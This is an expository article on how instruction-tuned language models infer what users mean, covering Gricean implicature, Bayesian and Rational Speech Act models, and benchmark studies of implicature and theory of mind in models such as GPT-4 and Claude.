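# Implicit priors over user intent in instruction-tuned language models

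## How a listener infers what a request means

An instruction-tuned language model is a text-generating system trained to carry out users' requests. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Requests in ordinary language leave a lot out. Someone who pastes in a draft and types "give me the short version" hasn't said how short it should be, who will read it, or whether to keep their own sentences. The model responds anyway, and its response will suit some of the people who might have typed those words better than others.

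Research on implicit priors over user intent studies the assumptions that instruction-tuned language models make about their users. A person's *intent* is what they want done, including what they leave unsaid. A *prior over intent* is the probability of each possible intent before considering the wording. Nobody needs to have chosen the prior or written it down. Researchers ask whether a model interprets a request by combining a prior with the wording, as probability theory prescribes, and how training determines that prior. Both questions draw on an account of human conversation that predates language models.

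### What speakers leave unsaid

The philosopher H. P. Grice was the first to study systematically how a speaker's meaning can differ from the meaning of the sentence they use. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." Barb means that she isn't going, though her sentence doesn't mean that. Grice called this *implicature*. It depends on the conversation. If Alan had asked what she was doing that day, he would have learned from the same answer only that she'd be at work.

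Grice's explanation starts from a Cooperative Principle, the presumption that people contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires. Under it come four maxims: be truthful, be as informative as necessary, be relevant, be clear. Alan can then work out Barb's meaning. She has told him about her job when he asked about a party. He has no reason to think she has stopped cooperating, and her answer is relevant only if she believes that work rules the party out. She can expect him to see this, and she has done nothing to head it off. So she means no. (Grice reserved the term for things people convey by stating something, so the unspoken half of a request falls outside his definition. The hearer's task is much the same.)

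This kind of reasoning requires *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their actions. Suppose a colleague asks for "the folder on my desk", but you know that someone has moved it to a drawer. You fetch it from the drawer. To do so, you have to distinguish the colleague's belief about where the folder is from your own, and work out which folder they meant despite the mistaken description.

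Grice's recipe licenses inferences that hearers don't draw. A hearer concludes from "Some athletes smoke" that not all do, because a speaker in a position to say "all" would have said it. But "several" is also stronger than "some", so by the same reasoning the hearer should conclude that it's false that several athletes smoke, which hardly anyone would mean. The speaker might also have avoided "all" because they didn't know whether it was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these differences among the field's outstanding problems. Requests raise the same difficulty, because a perfectly cooperative person who asks for "the short version" could want any of several things, and Grice's maxims provide no way to weigh them.

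### Bayes' rule for a request

Probability theory does supply one. Write m for a possible intent and u for the words the person used. Bayes' rule is then

P(m | u) = P(u | m) P(m) / Σ P(u | m′) P(m′)

where the sum runs over every intent m′ under consideration. P(m) is the prior. P(u | m) is the *likelihood*, how probable this wording is from someone who has that intent. The result, P(m | u), is the *posterior*, the probability of the intent once the listener has taken the wording into account. The denominator is the same for every intent, so most authors drop it and write that the posterior is proportional (∝) to likelihood times prior.

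Suppose the user who asks for "the short version" of the draft wants either a light trim, with a prior of 0.8, or a one-paragraph summary, with a prior of 0.2. People who want a trim usually say something like "tighten this", so the likelihood that they would say "the short version" is only 0.05. The likelihood is 0.5 for people who want a summary. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the trim and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the summary. The posterior for the summary is 0.10 / 0.14, or about 0.71, so the wording makes the summary more likely even though the trim started out four times as likely.

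If the priors change to 0.97 for a trim and 0.03 for a summary while the likelihoods stay the same, the products become 0.0485 and 0.015, and the posterior for the summary falls to 0.24. Since the wording is ten times as likely under a summary as under a trim, the two readings are equally probable when the prior for a summary is one in eleven, about 0.09. Two models with priors on either side of that value would return quite different documents, even with identical likelihoods for the phrase. A user who got the wrong document would probably complain that the model had misunderstood the words, when the error was in its prior over what users want.

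A model's *default reading* is the interpretation it acts on when the request and its context leave the meaning unclear. With a probability of 0.71, the summary is a reasonable default, but it would still disappoint more than a quarter of the people who asked. Whether the model should check with them first depends on how bad the consequences of a wrong guess would be.

### Where the likelihood comes from

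The likelihoods in that example were given without explanation. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, derives them from the assumption that speakers choose words that will get their meaning across. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out the basic model in three steps, using a game with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may use one word to pick out one object.

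The first step is a *literal listener*, L₀, who rules out whatever the word is false of and makes no further inference:

L₀(m | u) ∝ true(u, m) P(m)

Here true(u, m) is 1 if the word fits the object and 0 if it doesn't. With equal priors, "blue" gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each, while "circle" gives the blue circle a probability of 1.

Next comes a *speaker*, S₁, who picks words by their effect on that literal listener:

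S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α[log L₀(m | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as its length, and α sets how strongly the speaker favors the best option. With C(u) = 0 and α = 1, a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3, because "circle" is twice as effective. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally effective, so each has probability 1/2.

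Last is the *pragmatic listener*, L₁, who applies Bayes' rule with that speaker as the likelihood:

L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) P(m)

On hearing "blue", this listener assigns a probability of 0.6 to the blue square and 0.4 to the blue circle. "Blue" describes both equally well, but a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", so the listener favours the square. If the prior probability of the circle is more than one and a half times that of the square, the listener favours the circle instead.

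The parameter α represents how rational the listener assumes the speaker to be. At 0 the speaker chooses words at random, and as α grows the speaker settles on the single best word. *Colors in Context* (2017) notes that a listener who expects reliably good choices treats a less than optimal word as a sign that the speaker meant something else. Raising α from 1 to 4 in the game above increases the probability the listener assigns to the blue square from 0.6 to 0.89. With a request, a listener at high α infers a great deal from a user typing "the short version" when "tighten this" was available. At very low α, the listener learns almost nothing from the choice of phrase and relies on the prior.

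Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, state that the "rational" in Rational Speech Act (RSA) describes what the listener assumes about the speaker, perhaps optimistically, so speakers need not actually be rational. Scontras and colleagues note that modellers have no independent grounds for setting α and generally fit it to the data, which can partly compensate for a poor match elsewhere in an RSA model.

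The speaker can also be one of the unknowns. An extended version of the model gives the listener a second prior, over kinds of speaker s:

L(m, s | u) ∝ S(u | m, s) P(s) P(m)

Someone who says that an electric kettle cost a thousand dollars is either reporting the price or complaining about it. Kettles so rarely cost that much that the listener infers a complaint about a price that was high but within the normal range. Similarly, an executive between meetings and an author with a word limit may need different documents when they ask for "the short version", and a listener who can't see which of them is typing has to make an assumption about who is asking.

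Goodman and Frank describe simple reference games in which participants divided $100 in bets among the possible referents, and the model's predictions closely matched their average bets. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) applies the model to "Alex ate some of the cookies", said of a plate of four. If "some" is taken literally, Alex could have eaten one, two, three or four cookies, each with probability 0.25. A speaker who knew that Alex ate all four would say "all" four times as often as "some", so a pragmatic listener who hears "some" lowers the probability of four to about 0.06. If the listener already knows that Alex finishes every plate, the model predicts that four will remain the most likely answer even after "some". Early evidence suggests that priors affect this type of inference less than the model predicts, though they matter a good deal in reference games and in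 the interpretation of general statements such as "birds fly".

In one experiment, participants read that John threw fifteen marbles into a pool and that, according to an onlooker, some of them sank. They concluded that the rest had not sunk, although marbles normally do. In the explanation that Scontras and colleagues report, the word "some" surprises listeners, so they revise their prior and decide that they are in a strange world where marbles sometimes float. A language model that followed Bayes' rule with a fixed prior might therefore interpret some sentences less like a human than a model that didn't.

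Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that RSA nonetheless suits language models better than Grice's theory, which relies on assumptions specific to human communicators. The argument has some merit, because RSA's three equations require only probabilities, not a listener who understands what the speaker expects them to understand. But a chatbot's user is human, so RSA's model of the speaker still depends on assumptions about people.

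### How a language model comes to have a reading at all

Developers build a chat model in stages, without anyone entering probabilities such as 0.8 for a trim and 0.2 for a summary. They first train a network to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues text and has no particular tendency to help anyone. Given the line "Write a poem about autumn", it may continue with "using at least five words from the list above", because similar lines appear on school worksheets.

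*Instruction tuning* continues a model's training on requests paired with good responses. For example, a request for a poem about autumn is paired with a poem, and the model learns to respond with one. The poem's writer had to choose its length and whether it should rhyme, so the example also reflects the writer's guess about what people who ask for poems want.

In *preference tuning*, developers train the model to produce responses that raters prefer, often using a second model that predicts the raters' choices. Suppose raters compare two responses to a request for "the short version", a trimmed draft and a one-paragraph summary, and keep picking the summary. After tuning, the model will return summaries more often, but it is harder to tell what changed inside it. The model may now treat summaries as something users want more often in general, or treat the phrase as stronger evidence that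 they want one, or it may simply have picked up a habit of writing paragraphs.

### Three senses of "prior"

Saying that a model has a prior can mean one of three things. The model may give a prior in its *stated* answer, such as "about 20" when asked how many in a hundred users who paste in a draft want a summary. Its *choices* may imply a prior, which a researcher can estimate by giving it many requests that barely hint at the intent and counting its responses of each kind. Or its *internal states* may encode a prior, which a researcher can try to recover with a probe, a simple statistical model that reads a quantity off the network's internal activity. A prior of either of the last two kinds is a *de facto prior*, regardless of what the model outputs when asked and whether anyone chose it.

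Psychologists have long measured people's priors both directly and indirectly. For a study of exaggeration, researchers directly asked participants how probable various prices were. For the game with coloured shapes, according to Scontras and colleagues, Frank and Goodman told participants that a speaker had used an unknown word for one of the objects and asked them to guess which one. The word gave participants no information about which object the speaker meant, so their guesses reflected their prior expectations.

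A model's choice of response doesn't usually isolate its prior. A posterior of 0.71 that the user wants a summary can come from a prior of 0.2 and wording ten times as likely under that intent as under the alternative, or from a prior of 0.5 and wording 2.5 times as likely. The choice also depends on the consequences of a wrong guess, since a model might return a summary because the user can reject it in seconds. To infer a prior from behaviour, a researcher has to fix the likelihood and these consequences by some other means.

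The three priors need not agree. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds and learn after each round which flight the user preferred. In one model, trained on the users' true choices, probes of the internal states recovered beliefs about the user that held more information than the model's recommendations used. The model was inferring a taste in flights over several rounds, so the result shows that such a gap between internal states and choices can exist, but not that one exists for a single ambiguous request.

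### Matching an inference and computing one

A model that always answers "the short version" with a one-paragraph summary gives the Bayesian answer in the first example above without doing any inference, but it gives the wrong answer where the prior for a summary is 0.03. A model's answers can therefore *match* what Bayesian inference would produce without the model *computing* the inference, which would require it to hold something like a prior and a likelihood and combine them. RSA's proponents claim only that people's interpretations match the results of Bayesian inference. Scontras and colleagues and Goodman and Frank both present RSA as a description of the problem a listener solves, and leave open the mental steps that solve it.

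A close match between a network's predictions and Bayesian ones can still be informative. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cites controlled tasks with known correct posteriors as evidence that a trained network can approximate Bayesian prediction. It argues, however, that this does not make training itself Bayesian updating over the network's weights.

Better evidence of computation comes from varying one ingredient at a time and checking whether the answers change as they should. Each row of the table changes one ingredient from the starting case for "the short version", using illustrative numbers.

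| What changes | Case | Probability of a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Priors 0.8 and 0.2, likelihoods 0.05 and 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Prior | Nearly all users of this tool want trims (0.97 and 0.03) | 0.24 |
| Wording | "A slightly shorter version" (likelihoods 0.4 and 0.02) | 0.01 |
| Alternatives | A "Summarise" button sits beside the text box, so few who want a summary type the phrase (0.05 and 0.05) | 0.20 |
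| Speaker | The user is known to choose words loosely (0.15 and 0.3) | 0.33 |

The row for alternatives is the most informative. The user's words and the mix of intents are unchanged, but the phrase no longer carries information about intent, so the posterior returns to the prior. A fixed association between phrase and response would not capture this change.

In one experiment that Goodman and Frank describe, researchers varied how quickly the speaker could type each message on an on-screen keyboard, and participants' interpretations shifted with the difficulty as RSA predicts. In another, researchers varied whether the speaker had opened all the letters before reporting that some had cheques inside, and RSA predicted how participants' interpretations differed with what the speaker could know. With requests, it is difficult to change only one ingredient of the inference, because a prompt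 that makes the user sound careless may also make them sound like someone who wants a summary.

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, applied the same logic to nine language models that estimated lengths, positions, distances and durations. A Bayesian estimate is a weighted average of the evidence and the prior expectation. The weight on the prior is τₚ / (τₚ + τₓ), where τₚ is the precision of the prior and τₓ that of the measurement. Estimates that drift towards the middle of the range fit this formula, but they also fit a crude rule of leaning towards some anchor. So the researchers blurred the images or lengthened the history of earlier trials, either of which should raise the weight on the prior, and scored each model on whether its weight rose. More accurate models mostly did better, but GPT-5 Mini was perfect on text and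 still combined visual cues inefficiently. A model gets no credit when its weight on the prior ends up above 0.9, because it is then nearly ignoring what it was shown. Below that cut-off, only the direction of the shift counts, so a model could raise the weight too much and still get full marks.

Correct shifts in behaviour do not show what mechanism produces them, so Tsvilodub and colleagues set four increasingly strict requirements. A model should act as a Bayesian would, its internal states should represent the right beliefs, those beliefs should cause its choices, and it should turn them into choices as maximising expected benefit prescribes. They compared the model that learned from users' true choices with a second one, trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant. The second agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, against 69% for the first and about a third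 by chance. Its mistakes were also more Bayesian, favouring the ideal assistant's second choice far more than its last. Probes found its beliefs closer to the correct ones. It met the causal requirement only in part, because injecting a prior into its internal states could shift its recommendations, but no single layer or position in the text accounted for the effect. This model also had Bayesian answers to learn from and a task with a correct posterior, whereas ordinary instruction tuning has neither when it comes to what people mean by "the short version".

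## Tests of implicature and theory of mind

In many tests of whether language models understand what people mean, researchers give a model a short conversation or story, ask what someone meant or believed, and count how often its answer matches a key or the answer most people gave. These tests measure neither a prior nor a likelihood. A high score shows that the model usually arrives at the right reading, which is what a user cares about. It is harder to tell whether the model inferred that reading, because simpler methods can produce the same answers.

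### Yes-or-no implicatures

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested whether models could interpret indirect replies such as "I have to work". They took 600 exchanges from an existing collection of English dialogues, each containing a question, an indirect answer and a label recording whether the answer means yes or no. They wrote out each exchange twice, ending one version with the statement that the reply means yes and the other with the statement that it means no. The two versions differ only in the last word. A model passes an item if it gives the correct version the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Because models can be sensitive to phrasing, the researchers repeated the test with six templates, three written as ordinary sentences and three laid out as labelled fields. Twenty people also took the test, with five answering each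 item, and averaged 86.2%.

The models fell into four categories by training. The table gives one model from each, with its accuracy in percent.

| Category | Training after text prediction | Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | GPT-3 | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| Dialogue | Conversations | BlenderBot | 53.4 | 53.3 |
| Benchmark-level instructions | One written instruction for each whole dataset | Flan-T5 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
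| Example-level instructions | A new instruction for every example | GPT-4 | 81.8 | 82.0 |

No base model scored above about 61% without examples. GPT-4 rose to 86.5%, matching the average person, when the researchers showed it examples with written-out reasoning and had it reason the same way. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning at the level of single examples is important for understanding implicature.

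The comparison can't establish that on its own. The four models in the table come from three developers and differ in size, data and architecture, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 or exactly how it trained the model. Ruis and colleagues also scored GPT-4 differently. They had no access to its probabilities, so they told it to answer yes or no and marked what it wrote. They acknowledge that they ran no controlled comparison of training methods.

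The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a pair of models from Cohere, which made its Command model by tuning its own base model of the same size. With five examples in the prompt, Command scored 75.4% and the base model 65.1%. With no examples, they scored 60.2% and 58.5%, a gap smaller than either model's variation across prompt templates. A single example raised Command's score to 72.8%, and examples with randomly assigned answers helped just as much as correct ones. The examples apparently helped Command more by showing the expected format than by teaching implicature, so some of the low scores may reflect confusion about the task. Studies that follow one model through its training, covered in a later section, remove most of the differences between model families.

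Ruis and colleagues also sorted some of the items by how much context they require. When someone asks "You know all these people?" and hears "Some", the reply means no in nearly any conversation. A model could get this right by learning a link between "some" and "not all". When someone declines a nightcap with "I've gotta get up early", the listener has to work out what the morning has to do with the drink. Both people and models did worse on the items that depend on context. GPT-4 and Command scored about the same on those items, and GPT-4's overall lead came mostly from items like "Some", which require little inference.

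Models now have little room to improve on this test, since even the best human annotators scored only about 90%. The newer scores come from a smaller and quite different task.

### Indirect requests to a chatbot

The party example involves a reply to a question, but chatbot users mostly open with a request or a remark. Hota and Jokinen sorted such messages into three classes in *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), according to what a cooperative assistant should do first. An *information-seeking* message, such as "I keep hearing about X and I do not get it", implies that the user wants an explanation. A *direction-seeking* message, such as "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing", implies that the user wants help with what to do. An *expressive* message, such as "I feel so relieved today", calls for acknowledgement before anything else.

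In the first of their three experiments, 51 people and five models sorted 30 messages into these classes. GPT-4o agreed with the most common human label on 26 messages, GPT-4 on 22, and the smaller models Mistral 7B and Llama 2 on 16 and 15. GPT-3.5 agreed on 10, the number expected from guessing among three classes. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the newest of the five, in May 2024, so these results are for models several generations old, although they were published recently.

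People agreed only moderately on the labels. For one message, just 43% of them chose the most common label, so treating it as correct ignores most readers. Hota and Jokinen therefore also compared each model's scores for the classes with the full distribution of human labels. This comparison is closer to testing a listener's posterior, which is also a distribution, because accuracy checks only the most probable label. GPT-4's scores were closer to the human distribution than GPT-4o's in all three classes, although GPT-4o had matched the most common label more often.

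The second experiment tested whether interpreting a message correctly improves the reply. Models wrote replies with or without a short description of the message's class, and 84 participants rated them on a five-point scale without knowing which were which. The description raised ratings of relevance and quality overall, mostly by 0.2 to 0.4 points, though the quality of replies to information-seeking messages barely changed. In the third experiment, 29 new participants compared ten pairs of replies side by side and chose the one written with the description 68% of the time. The researchers had picked pairs whose ratings had differed sharply, so the figure does not estimate users' general preferences.

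These ratings show that users notice when a reply addresses what they implied. As Hota and Jokinen stress, the ratings don't measure a model's own ability to infer what users imply, because the description supplied much of the answer. No model received a description of the wrong class, so some of the gain could have come simply from having more guidance.

### Hints and faux pas

Theory-of-mind tests use direct questions about a character's beliefs and wishes. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five psychological tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. They ran each test in 15 separate chats and compared the scores with those of about 50 people per test.

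The *hinting task* is the closest of the five to interpreting a request. Each short story ends with a hint, as when a friend near a closed window says "It's a bit hot in here" to get you to open it. A correct answer must give both the remark's meaning and the action the speaker wants. GPT-4 scored significantly higher than people, GPT-3.5 about the same and LLaMA2-70B lower. Psychologists had published ten of the stories years earlier, so the researchers wrote six new ones. No model did worse on the new stories, which is good evidence that the models had not memorised the answers, particularly as they had to explain the hints in their own words. However, every story contains a hint, so a model that treats any closing remark as a veiled request would also do well.

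A similar problem appeared in the faux pas test, where the researchers investigated it further. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. LLaMA2-70B got every item right in all but one of its runs, outperforming people, while GPT-4 did notably worse than people. The GPT models claimed that the speaker had known in only two of 349 responses. They usually replied that the story didn't give enough information to tell.

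When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every item correctly. It had scored low before because it avoided committing to an answer. In Bayesian terms, its answers suggest that its posterior favoured the right explanation but its threshold for stating one was high. Strachan and colleagues suspect that the high threshold came from training against unsupported claims.

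LLaMA2-70B scored almost perfectly on the original test, but the right answer was "no" for every story, so a model that always assumes the speaker didn't know would pass without reading closely. The researchers therefore wrote stories with three alternative endings. In one, Amanda meets Michael at a school reunion. He was known at school as an awkward boy who wrote poetry. She either tells him about an awkward poet she hopes to avoid, asks him where the bar is, or asks whether he still writes poetry. People and GPT-4 shifted towards "she didn't recognise him" after the insult and towards "she did" after the question about poetry. LLaMA2-70B also shifted after the insult, but it gave similar answers whether Amanda asked about the bar or the poetry. It seems to have done well on the original test because it had a strong de facto prior that speakers don't know things.

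On the neutral ending, GPT-4 answered that it couldn't tell in 42 of 90 responses, compared with 28 of 303 for people. An assistant with the same tendency might respond with a clarifying question where most people would guess.

### Inferring a state of mind and using it

A model that can describe someone's beliefs when asked may still ignore them in other tasks. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories set in places such as shops, hospitals and offices. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the chips inside are mouldy. The researchers asked each model whether Mary was likely to know about the mould, whether she would pay for the can or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The table shows accuracy in percent on these three types of question across all the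 stories. Random guessing would score 50.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Scores far below 50 indicate a consistent error rather than guessing. The models mostly judged Mary as though she knew what the reader had been told. Ambiguity in the word "reasonable" may explain some of the gap, since it could mean sensible given what Mary knew or sensible given the facts. That ambiguity wouldn't explain the errors about what she would do next.

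Gu and colleagues then tried several remedies. Telling a model to consider everyone's mental state made little difference, and asking it to reason step by step helped only somewhat. For instance, GPT-4o still concluded after such reasoning that a neighbour would avoid a toolbox with a snake inside, although the neighbour could not have known about the snake. Reminding a model of its own answer to the awareness question worked much better. With that reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement, while GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement.

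The same could happen with a request. A model might correctly answer yes when asked whether a user is new to programming, then write them an explanation suited to an expert. A test that measured only the model's stated belief about the user would miss this failure.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) make this objection to the whole field in their position paper *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*. They separate *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to respond well to it. They measure the literal kind by the share of correct predictions and the functional kind by regret, the reward a player loses by not making the best response:

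Δ = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r*ₜ is the reward for the best response in round t, and rₜ is the reward the player earned. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, someone who plays at random against an opponent who always plays rock has an expected regret of 1 per round.

Riemer and colleagues had open models play 100 rounds against opponents who never changed their move. Llama 2 70B Chat predicted the opponent's move 92% of the time, yet its regret was 0.86 per round, not much better than random play. Its regret would have been 0.12 if it had acted on its own predictions. People normally use their predictions when they act, so a prediction test is a fair shortcut for testing their behavior, but it wasn't for these models.

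The models discussed above were fairly early. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about later ones. Six models were placed in simulated buildings and had to move people and objects to give characters particular beliefs, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. GPT-5 succeeded on roughly 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants. On tasks that required a false belief, it did about as well when acting as when answering questions about the same situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it answered questions.

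So at least one model could use its predictions, but only in this kind of task. GPT-5's results also varied more across settings than people's did, and the same model scored 40% on judgements like the one about Mary.

### Acting on an incomplete instruction

Most of these tests place the model outside the scene, but *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) makes it a helper that receives instructions. A simulated person on a grid of rooms wants one of several gems behind locked doors. The person walks towards a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" The gem behind it is also blocked by a yellow door, so a good helper brings both keys. Eight of the 20 instructions were clear, six left something out and six were ambiguous.

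Fifty-two students with science and engineering backgrounds played the helper and identified the intended goal 80.4% of the time. Given nearly the same information, with two worked problems, GPT-4o scored 50%, DeepSeek-R1 60% and Google's Gemma-3-27B 5%. Gemma tended to fetch exactly the key the person had named. The scores rose to 85%, 80% and 30%, respectively, when the models were given seven worked examples and extra rules, including one to infer the desired gem from the person's movements and the layout.

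Saad and colleagues describe the 85% and 80% as comparable to human performance, but the students had neither the extra examples nor the extra rules. With only 20 scenarios, the difference between 80% and 85% is a single scenario. It is fairer to compare the students and models under similar conditions, where the students scored higher. The higher model scores do show that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could often identify the goal when the prompt included examples and rules for finding it.

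The models also had to label each instruction as clear or unclear. Under the plainer prompt, GPT-4o labelled all 20 instructions unclear, so it caught all 12 that were unclear but was right only 60% of the time.

### Altered tasks and unfamiliar stories

Much of the dispute over these tests concerns the *Sally-Anne task*, which psychologists devised for children. Sally leaves a toy on the bed and goes out. Anne hides it under the bed. To predict that Sally will look on top of the bed, one has to distinguish where she believes the toy is from where it actually is. The story and its many variants appear widely online, so a model may have learned the answer from its training data.

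In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to the task that reverse the correct answer. If the toy is in a transparent container, for example, Sally can see where it is when she returns. Models often gave the familiar answer anyway, and Ullman took this as evidence that they lacked a robust theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues repeated the test and found the same weakness in GPT models. They also gave the altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Failing an altered task therefore doesn't by itself prove that theory of mind is absent. A person or a model might have stuck to the familiar script or overlooked what transparency implies. But the human results don't show that models pass the original task by reasoning about Sally.

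Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, addressed contamination by generating stories that no model could have seen. Their program moves characters between rooms at random, apart from a few planned events that leave one character with an outdated belief about where another is. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 100% on the Sally-Anne story, but 75% and 87% respectively on new stories of the same length. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the same program. Contamination could explain the models' lower scores on the new stories, although random plots may simply be harder to follow.

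To test whether models could track beliefs as well as follow the plot, the researchers wrote some questions in two forms. The first was about where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. The second had the same answer but didn't mention beliefs. It was about where Alice went when the three were last in a room together. In stories of 100 events, every model in the main comparison did worse on the belief questions. GPT-5.4, a much later model than GPT-4, scored only nine percentage points higher than GPT-4 on them.

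GPT-4's most common error was to reply that it didn't have enough information, as it had with the faux pas stories. DeepSeek-R1 often ran out of space while reconstructing the plot. Other models chose the place where the characters first met, a shortcut that OpenAI's o3-mini used especially often on the harder questions. All of these count equally as wrong answers, but only the shortcut is clearly a substitute for tracking beliefs.

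### Why the same score can have different causes

Training experiments show that language models can score well on theory-of-mind tests without writing out clear reasoning about beliefs. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) describes models trained on theory-of-mind tasks by reinforcement learning. A model with seven billion parameters became more accurate and wrote legible reasoning about who believed what. Models with three billion or fewer also became accurate, even on tests outside their training, but their written reasoning became shorter and less meaningful. Fine-tuning on example answers often matched or beat reinforcement learning, without teaching the models to reason in writing. These results don't rule out that the small models tracked beliefs internally.

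A model's accuracy at choosing the intended reading does not show whether it has the right posterior over user intent. Suppose 100 people ask for "the short version" and 71 of them want a one-paragraph summary, matching the posterior of 0.71 in the earlier example. A model that computes this posterior and acts on the likelier reading satisfies 71 people. So does a model that always responds to the phrase with a summary without inferring intent, and so does one that wrongly assigns 99% probability to the summary reading. A model that has the correct posterior but samples a reading from it satisfies about 59 people on average (0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 0.59), so it scores lower than the other three.

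Changing the prior will separate these models, but asking more questions of the same type won't. In the earlier case where nearly all users of the tool want light trims, a model that takes this into account satisfies 76 people in 100, and the model with the habit satisfies 24. The test with three endings to the reunion story exposed LLaMA2-70B in much the same way, by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changed. A model could still pass by learning a separate association for each circumstance, but this becomes less plausible with each new combination of users, wording and alternatives it handles correctly.

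## Experiments that measure the prior and the inference separately

Changing the circumstances of a remark can show that a model fails to adjust its interpretation, but not which part of the inference failed. Some researchers therefore measure the parts separately. They ask the model how probable each meaning is before anyone has spoken, which gives its stated prior, and how likely a speaker who intends each meaning would be to choose certain words, which gives its likelihoods. In a separate prompt, they ask what an actual remark means. By Bayes' rule, the first two answers determine what the third should be. If the model answers differently, either it doesn't combine its prior and likelihoods as a Bayesian listener would, or the probabilities it states aren't the ones it uses.

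### A kettle for $10,000

Prices suit this method because most people know roughly what things cost. If Daniel says of his new electric kettle, "It cost $10,000," a friend will take it as a complaint. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025), Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro would interpret such remarks the same way, reusing an experiment that Justine Kao and colleagues had run on people in 2014.

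In one set of prompts, someone who had bought a kettle, a watch or a laptop told a friend what it cost. The model rated from 0 to 1 how probable it was that the item had really cost each of a range of prices, such as $50, $51 and $500, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to add up to 1. To get the model's stated priors, other prompts left out the conversation and asked it to rate how likely someone was to buy the item at each price, and how likely a buyer who had paid that price was to find it expensive.

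The models' priors were close to people's, but their interpretations weren't. The table shows each model's correlation with human answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Ratings | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior: what the item costs | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Prior: whether that price seems expensive | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Interpretation of the remark | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

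The models mostly tended to take the stated price literally. As the price rose, only Claude became steadily more likely to read it as an exaggeration. Claude's readings were also the closest to people's for the kettle.

Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated what each language model should have answered by putting its priors into the RSA model that Kao's team had developed for people, in which Daniel may want to convey the price, his annoyance, or both. The calculated answers correlated with human interpretations at above 0.9, but with the same language models' own interpretations at 0.635 at best, for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge the inference requires but don't apply it consistently.

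The comparison favors the RSA calculation, because the researchers fitted two of its parameters to the human data and did not fit the models' direct answers. One parameter sets the extra effort of saying an exact number such as $51, and the other sets people's reluctance to give extreme ratings. The fitting also makes the 0.635 harder to interpret, because it compares each model with a listener tuned to behave like a person. A Bayesian listener with the same priors but different parameter values might have matched the model better.

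A model with a sensible prior can still take an exaggeration literally if it assumes that people rarely exaggerate, so its likelihoods matter as well as its prior. Suppose a kettle costs either $50, with a prior of 0.999, or $10,000, with a prior of 0.001, and that 90% of people who pay $10,000 say so. If 2% of those who paid $50 would complain that it cost $10,000, the literal reading has a posterior of only about 0.04. The posterior reaches 0.9 only if at most one in 10,000 of them would exaggerate like this.

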